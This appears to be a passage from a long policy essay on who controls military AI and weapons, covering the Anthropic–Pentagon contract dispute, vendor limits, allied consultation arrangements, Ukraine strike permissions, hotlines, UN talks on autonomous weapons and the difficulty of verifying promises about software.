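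But every AI company trains its models, including any company that might replace Anthropic. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This opacity is a reason to test every model and keep alternatives ready, but it only weakly supports singling out a vendor that wrote its limits into the contract, where the buyer could read them.

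Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. As of early December, no decision on the petition is publicly known.

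### What other AI companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The excerpts it published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

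The clause on weapons depends heavily on what Pentagon policy requires. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, an autonomous weapon that had passed its review might satisfy the clause. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so loosening the directive later would not loosen the contract. But the Pentagon wrote those rules and interprets them.

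OpenAI's agreement gives it more technical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software it controls and the involvement of employees with security clearances. If that software can block a request, OpenAI can affect an operation directly, whereas Anthropic could only point to its contract. Lin's order records that Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the work, and outsiders cannot test either company's account without seeing the system.

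Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. In April, *The Information* reported that Google had agreed to let its models be used for any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly said that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it also denied Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google therefore has no clear way to enforce those limits.

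The Pentagon found willing suppliers, as Hegseth had told Anthropic it could, but these agreements do not show that the suppliers think their models are ready for autonomous weapons. A company may accept "any lawful use" because it expects the Pentagon to be careful, or because it saw what happened to Anthropic after it refused.

### The case for letting vendors set limits

The best argument for vendor limits is that the vendor may know most about where its product fails. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, and Amodei described the company's proposed limits as based on the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Aircraft makers set maximum speeds and loads for similar reasons, and air forces generally respect them. The Pentagon knows far more about combat, but it would not learn from that how often a model invents a fact or misreads an image.

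This argument supports limits on particular versions of a model for as long as test results justify them, but it gives less support to a permanent ban. If a later version identified tanks more reliably than soldiers do, a restriction based on reliability should change.

Companies and their employees can also object on grounds of conscience. A free country normally lets people refuse to make weapons, as DuPont did after 1945, and engineers may have agreed to build a product only on the promise that it would not be used for killing. But conscience is a stronger reason to let a company stay out of a project than to let it control how others use a product it has already sold.

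The third argument is that technology can move faster than the law. No American statute yet bans autonomous weapons. American agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records on a scale legislators never considered. Until Congress acts, "any lawful use" may include uses most voters would want banned. A vendor's refusal can at least bring the question into public view, as this one did.

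Anthropic's restriction on weapons applied only to lethal autonomous warfare, so it would apparently have allowed the process that led to the strike on the school in Minab. To prevent such errors, a company would have to restrict how quickly people approve targets, which it cannot observe from outside.

### The case against

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The principle behind the accusation, that a vendor should not hold such a veto, is still sound, because the head of a software company, unlike a president, does not answer to voters. Musk's reported order near Kherson is a much better example of one, because he decided how far an army could advance.

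The limits a company sets also depend on who owns it. Google could drop its pledge on weapons, and DJI could drop its flight restrictions, without anyone else's consent. A government that relied on companies to prevent misuse would have a different policy for each supplier, and any of those policies could change suddenly.

Uncertainty about a vendor is especially harmful in war. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A commander who half expects a tool to fail may hold forces back to cover for it, or avoid using it. This objection is strong when the vendor can disable its product, but weaker when the vendor has no access to the model and has only restricted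 its use in writing, because the commander then knows exactly what the restriction covers.

An enemy can also put pressure on a vendor directly. Isaacson wrote that Musk had spoken to the Russian ambassador in Washington, who warned that an attack on Crimea would bring a nuclear response. If that warning influenced the refusal, Russia deterred a Ukrainian attack by frightening a supplier rather than Ukraine's government. Companies have factories, customers and staff in many countries, so other states could apply similar pressure through trade or arrests.

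### Comparing the remedies

Governments and vendors can reduce these dangers in several ways, and each works best against a different one.

| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Limits agreed before deployment | Disputes over permitted uses in the middle of an operation | Vague wording, and breaches that the vendor cannot see |
| No remote disablement in combat | A deliberate cut like the one reported near Kherson | Accidental failures, and misuse that continues |
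| Notice periods | Sudden withdrawal | A gap if the notice is too short |
| Replaceable models | Dependence on one company | New faults in the replacement |
| Statutory rules | Leaving basic limits to a company or a minister | Slow or absent legislation |

Limits agreed in advance should describe acts that both sides can recognise. "Lethal autonomous warfare" could mean a drone that chooses its own targets, or software that sends an approved target list to a thousand drones. The contract could use the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. It should also specify who checks compliance. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and officials would not show a company their war plans, so an inspector with a security clearance would have to do the checking.

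A ban on vendors disabling systems remotely matters most for networks and cloud services. It needs an exception for equipment the enemy has captured, but the customer should decide when the exception applies, as Ukraine did with its list of terminals. When a model runs on the customer's own computers, the surest protection is to give the vendor no access, an arrangement the Pentagon already had with Claude.

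A vendor should give at least as much notice as the customer needs to replace the product. The Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to change its terms but gave its own staff up to 180 days to remove Claude. If removal and replacement take 180 days, a vendor that gives 30 days' notice leaves the customer without a product for 150 days. The contract could prevent this by letting the customer keep its last accepted version until a replacement is ready. This would answer much of the D.C. Circuit's concern about models being frozen in place, because the old version would have to last for months rather than indefinitely.

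A replacement that is already tested and connected would shorten the gap much further. Claude was reportedly the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks before the dispute, which helps explain why the Pentagon could not quickly stop using it. By May the Pentagon had announced agreements for classified work with several companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Swapping models is still difficult because their advice differs. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues showed that models vary widely in how often they recommend nuclear threats, so a staff that changed models overnight could receive noticeably more aggressive advice even though no one had chosen a more aggressive policy. The reserve model should therefore pass the same tests as the main one, and officers should practise with it before they need it.

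Statutory rules are the best answer to the objection that companies lack a mandate. If Congress decided how much human control an autonomous weapon needs, every vendor would work under the same limit, and none would have to choose between its principles and its contract. Congress should also state that declining to sell, or openly insisting on a contract term, does not by itself make a company a security risk. Otherwise a vendor may find it safer to hide doubts that the military needs to hear before it deploys the product.

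On this evidence, a vendor should be free to decline a sale and to negotiate limits before delivery. Once a product is in service, the vendor should change it only by offering a new version that the customer can test and reject, and should never disable it during operations unless the customer asks. The government should be free to buy elsewhere, but it shouldn't punish a company for refusing.

A contract for the defensive software at the air base might contain these terms:

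1. You may stop selling to us, but you must give 180 days' notice. We may keep using the last version we accepted for a year after that.
2. We will use automatic fire only against uncrewed aircraft and only within 4 km of the base, because you have not tested it for anything else.
3. You may not change the software on our launchers. We will install a new version only after our own tests.
4. You may not disable the software, or any link it needs, unless we ask you to.
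5. If you discover a fault, you must telephone the duty officer at once. The base commander will decide what to do about it.
6. If you believe we have broken these terms, you may complain to the defence ministry's inspector general, who can see the launch records.

The fifth term matters most during an attack. Suppose the vendor discovers, while the forty drones are approaching, that the latest version sometimes mistakes light aircraft for drones. The vendor knows about the fault, but only the commander knows whether a light aircraft might be nearby. Switching the software off could leave the base undefended against the raid, whereas a telephone call would let the commander turn off automatic fire or accept the risk.

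The sixth term would be too slow for a system like Maven. An inspector might need weeks to investigate a complaint, and a force striking 400 targets a day would hit 5,600 in two weeks. A contract for targeting software should let the inspector general suspend a disputed use within hours. The defence secretary could lift the suspension only in writing and with notice to Congress. This would let the vendor raise concerns without giving it the power to switch off the software.

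## Dividing authority between allies, suppliers and adversaries

A contract can prohibit a company from switching off its software during a raid. Many forces also depend on another government for missiles, bases or satellite data, and that government may want a say because it could share the consequences. The United States and its allies had to settle such claims over nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and some of their arrangements guaranteed much more than others.

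### Two keys, joint decisions and promises to consult

A physical key lets its holder stop a weapon. A veto is a recognised right to forbid the weapon's use, whether or not a device enforces it. A duty to consult only requires one government to hear another before acting.

Royal Air Force crews operated 60 American Thor missiles in eastern England from 1959 to 1963. Under a 1958 agreement, the British and American governments had to decide together to launch them. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each government could therefore prevent a nuclear attack with these missiles but could not make the other join one.

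Britain had less control over the American bombers at its bases. In December 1950 Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington, alarmed by Harry Truman's remark that using the atomic bomb in Korea was under consideration. Truman told him privately that he would not use it without consulting Britain. Truman's advisers objected, and in the published statement he expressed only a desire to keep Attlee informed. In 1951 the two governments agreed that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" in the circumstances of the time. That wording comes close to a veto, but no British officer held a key to the bombers.

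The 1951 understanding also did not cover preparations. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including those in Britain, without first consulting the British government. The Soviet Union could have seen the alert as a step towards war. Britain could have had a second key to the American cruise missiles that arrived in 1983, but only by buying the missiles. Margaret Thatcher's government relied on the 1951 understanding instead.

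Elsewhere in NATO, allied crews flew the aircraft or manned the missiles, while American detachments held the warheads until the president released them. The ally could keep its aircraft on the ground, and the United States could withhold the warheads, although a lone sentry gave them poor protection until the weapons had locks. The ally could not block the use of weapons held by American units on its soil. West Germany, for example, could ground its own pilots but had no device to stop American artillery in Bavaria from firing a nuclear shell. For such cases, NATO agreed guidelines at Athens in 1962 under which the United States and Britain would consult the other allies if time and circumstances allowed.

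The advance instructions that Dwight Eisenhower approved in 1959 depended on these arrangements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* let the commander defend American forces on foreign territory, or retaliate from it, "subject to applicable agreements or understandings, if any" with the host government. The clause therefore protected only hosts that had already negotiated an agreement or understanding. A commander who could not reach Washington might not have been able to reach London or Bonn either, and the declassified text does not explain what to do if an agreement required a joint decision and he could reach neither government.

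| Arrangement | What it guaranteed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Two keys on Thor | Neither government could use the missiles alone | Every other American weapon |
| American custody of warheads for allied forces | Two separate refusals, as long as the guards or locks held | Weapons held by American units in the same country |
| Joint decision on British bases | A strong political claim to be asked | Enforcement, and alerts |
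| Athens guidelines | A hearing, if there was time | The decision itself |

Even a refusal that a host can enforce may not stop an attack. In 1986 Thatcher let American bombers fly from Britain to attack Libya, while France and Spain closed their airspace to them. The bombers flew around both countries and carried out the raid.

### Permission to strike inside Russia

Ukraine's suppliers have used modern versions of all three. A 2025 investigation by *The New York Times* described something close to a second key. American officers at a base in Wiesbaden, Germany, supplied coordinates for HIMARS rocket launchers. Ukrainian crews needed an electronic card to fire, and the Americans could deactivate the card at any time.

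The restrictions on strikes inside Russia worked more like a veto. In May 2024 Joe Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American weapons across the border near Kharkiv, where Russian troops were attacking from just inside their own territory. He kept the ban on firing ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to 300 km, into Russia. In September Vladimir Putin said that lifting such bans would put NATO countries at war with Russia, because Ukraine could not aim the missiles without Western satellites and personnel.

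On 17 November 2024, after North Korean troops had joined the fighting in Russia's Kursk region, news organisations reported that Biden had lifted the ban on Ukraine firing American ATACMS missiles into Russia. On 19 November Ukraine fired ATACMS at an arsenal in the Bryansk region, and Putin approved a looser nuclear doctrine the same day. Ukraine fired British Storm Shadow missiles at Kursk on 20 November. On 21 November Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

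Russia did not attack a NATO country, so its September warning overstated what it would do. Biden may still have been right to wait, because Moscow may have tolerated the change because it came in stages. But waiting had a military disadvantage, since American officials said Russia had already moved most of the aircraft bombing Ukraine out of the missiles' range.

In August 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Pentagon had set up a formal procedure for approving Ukrainian ATACMS strikes into Russia. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, had designed it, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had the final say. The Pentagon had reportedly refused at least one request. The procedure also covered Storm Shadow, because Ukraine relied on American data to aim it. Washington could therefore block a Storm Shadow strike even if Britain had supplied the missile and approved the attack.

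The same newspaper reported in October that authority to support these strikes had passed from Hegseth to the general commanding American forces in Europe shortly before Ukraine hit a chemical plant in Bryansk with Storm Shadow missiles. Donald Trump called the report false and said the United States had nothing to do with those missiles. Both of the newspaper's accounts of the procedure rely on unnamed officials. If they are right, the October change resembled the loosening of the drone-strike rules in 2017 and 2025, and it would be reasonable for routine military targets as long as political leaders had decided which classes of target were permitted.

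Targeting data gives a supplier faster control than weapons do. A delivered missile stays in the recipient's depot, but a supplier can cut off a data feed within minutes. Washington used this kind of control in March 2025, when it suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. However, a government that supplies coordinates for each strike is also more involved in the attack. When Putin argued in September 2024 that Ukraine depended on such help, he exaggerated the dependence for most weapons, though his argument was strongest for the missiles over which Washington had the most control.

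The greatest weakness of these restrictions is that they depended on where the weapon came from rather than how dangerous it was to strike the target. The *Journal* reported that from the spring of 2025 Ukraine needed Hegseth's approval to fire an American missile at a Russian depot. On 1 June Ukraine used its own drones to attack part of Russia's nuclear-capable bomber force, and Kyiv and Washington both said that the United States had received no advance notice. A strict veto over supplied missiles also gives the recipient a reason to build weapons that the supplier cannot restrict.

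Under a better bargain, the supplier would loosen its rules on ordinary military targets, and in return Ukraine would have to consult it before attacking nuclear forces with any weapon. Ukraine would have good reasons to hesitate, since a warning can leak and consultation can turn into a veto. The supplier might hesitate too, because it could no longer tell Moscow that it had not known about such an attack beforehand.

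### Influence through a shared targeting system

An ally that shares an AI targeting system can influence a strike without asking for a veto. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and a lawyer who has 30 seconds to advise. An ally provided the model that recommended the target, and an allied intelligence team that the commander has never met built the file. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?"

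The United States, Britain and NATO describe the human role in AI-mediated operations in different words, and Australia has not publicly chosen between them. As a result, according to an article in The Cove, deployed Australian commanders work to whichever standard the ally built into the tool. A commander may refuse a file but has no time to rebuild it. The article is one officer's account and doesn't show how often commanders work this way.

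An ally's technical settings can also change how carefully its partner reviews targets. Suppose the partner's national staff has 20 minutes to review each of 100 proposed targets a day. If the ally lowers the confidence score required for an object to be listed, and the list grows to 250, the same staff has eight minutes for each. The ally has not overruled the staff, whose government may not know about the change.

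An ally can also use its influence to restrain a partner. If it feared that the partner would attack Russian bombers, it could leave their airfields out of the images it shared. The partner might conclude that there was nothing there to hit, whereas after a formal veto it would at least know that the ally disagreed.

If an allied neighbouring state shared data from a more distant sensor, the commander of the air base with forty approaching drones could have 12 minutes to decide instead of two, enough to consult the capital. The neighbour has no say in whether the base fires, but it could force the decision from the capital back onto the commander by cutting the feed.

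Shared command networks can spread errors between allies. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon is extending its combined command network to major allies and also plans to integrate nuclear command and communications with the American part of that network. An outdated building record could then reach several headquarters, and each might treat the others' agreement as independent confirmation.

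Allies should therefore tell one another when they change a model, a threshold or the data they withhold, at least by category. The Cove proposes flagging targets that come from a partner's data or a recently updated model, and requiring a second person to approve the riskier ones. Under its checklist for lawyers, the lawyer checks whether Australian rules permit the strike, regardless of the standard in the tool. That check is useful only if the lawyer has some evidence that did not come from the ally.

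### Hotlines and rules at sea

Adversaries can agree on how to communicate and how close their forces may come to each other, even though they cannot share a targeting system. During the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October 1962 took roughly half a day to reach John F. Kennedy in full. The following June, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a hotline. It used teletype rather than telephone so that each leader would have a written text and time to think.

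The best evidence that the hotline helped each side understand the other's intentions, including hostile ones, comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, American carriers launched aircraft towards it. Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that the planes were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin threatened over the same line to take military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved a fleet closer.

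A crisis link between adversaries works only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Russia warned the United States of its Oreshnik missile launch through a nuclear-risk channel about 30 minutes beforehand, despite very bad relations between the two governments. The warning made it less likely that American officers would mistake the missile for a nuclear attack.

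The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller encounters. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other for years, and an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in 1967. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of the other side's formations and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at its ships. The agreement also restricted what aircraft could do near ships. Naval attachés exchanged complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review them.

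By one commonly cited count, incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40. Relations were also improving in the early 1970s, so the whole decline cannot be attributed to the agreement. The annual meetings are better evidence of its value, because they continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of the Korean airliner in 1983. The agreement did not settle territorial disputes, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

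The rules worked partly because a captain could see whether the other ship was obeying them. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of CNAS proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Such an agreement could require an uncrewed vessel to signal that no one is aboard and to keep a set distance from crewed ships. Rules about the vessel's software would be harder to include, because a captain on another ship could not see whether it complied.

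Hotlines are also too slow for the air base's two-minute decision. They can help with the later decision about retaliation, especially if one government says its drones attacked because of a fault. The other government cannot check that claim from a message, but it can see whether the remaining drones of that type land and stay on the ground.

### What states have promised about AI

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not provide for inspections or define human control. It also covered only the final decision, not the warnings and advice that inform it.

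The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), known as resolution 80/23, goes further by demanding human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. It quotes the American and Chinese affirmation and a broader one by France and Britain that covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

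None of those four governments voted for it. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. Their votes suggest they accept the principle more readily than outside scrutiny of how they apply it.

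Washington's position on military AI in general also hardened. It supported a resolution on the subject in 2024 but voted against a similar one that passed in committee by 166 to 5 in November 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The resolution mainly called for discussion, including a three-day meeting in 2026. In December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for keeping those weapons under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. No nuclear power attended their conference.

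Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. Before the review conference in Geneva that November, seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

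The conference ended before dawn on 21 November after hours of argument over a few words. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes a 2 a.m. draft that would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected. By 3:30 the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

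The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement, and it gives the experts a text to write and a deadline. But any one state can still block the result. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Some observers told Reuters that states should consider a separate process. That could produce a stronger treaty sooner, though probably without the countries that build most of the weapons.

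Even a strong treaty limiting what weapons may choose on their own would leave much of the problem of escalation authority unsolved. It would probably not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, or specify whether a sergeant or a head of government must approve an attack on nuclear forces.

### Can anyone check a promise about software?

Nuclear inspectors could use physical measurements to check compliance with a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do, and researchers do not yet agree on how to interpret a model's inner workings.

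Software is also easy to change. If 50 of a country's 1,000 launchers run a banned program, inspectors who examine 20 launchers at random have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. That chance falls to zero if the country reinstalls the permitted program on all of them an hour before the inspectors arrive.

A digital fingerprint would help a little. It is a short code calculated from a program, and it changes if anyone alters the program. Two states could exchange fingerprints of their permitted software without revealing the software, and after an accident an inspector could check whether the launcher's program matched. The inspector would still need access to the launcher, and someone could give the program a new list of targets without changing its fingerprint.

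Orders are even harder to inspect. In 1964, President Johnson inaccurately claimed that he alone controlled nuclear weapons. A Soviet government that believed him would have misjudged what might follow an attack on Washington. Outsiders reading today's pledges of human control have no better way to find out what a general is allowed to do when the president can't be reached.

Two Cold War cases suggest that an unverifiable promise is worth having when each side has its own reasons to keep it. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that he would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, with no inspections. Both leaders wanted scattered warheads back under central control, and most of the withdrawals happened, although American officials later accused Russia of not finishing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections either, but Soviet leaders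 thought that cheating would give them an advantage, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme in breach of it.

By that standard, the Biden-Xi statement has a fair chance of holding, because few leaders would want a machine to make the launch decision for them. A promise never to let software choose conventional targets would be much weaker, since a side that broke it might win battles, especially when communications are jammed. Such a promise can still matter inside a government. An officer who refuses to connect a program to the launch system can cite it, a legislature can ask how the ministry carries it out, and a leaked breach would embarrass the leaders who made it. The danger is that the other side will rely on the promise and relax precautions it still needs.

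Governments can get more from promises about actions the other side can see. The countries on either side of the air base's border could agree to keep armed drones at least 20 km from it unless they first give notice on a hotline. Each side's radar could detect a breach, and a drone flying at 3 km a minute would still need nearly seven minutes to reach the border.
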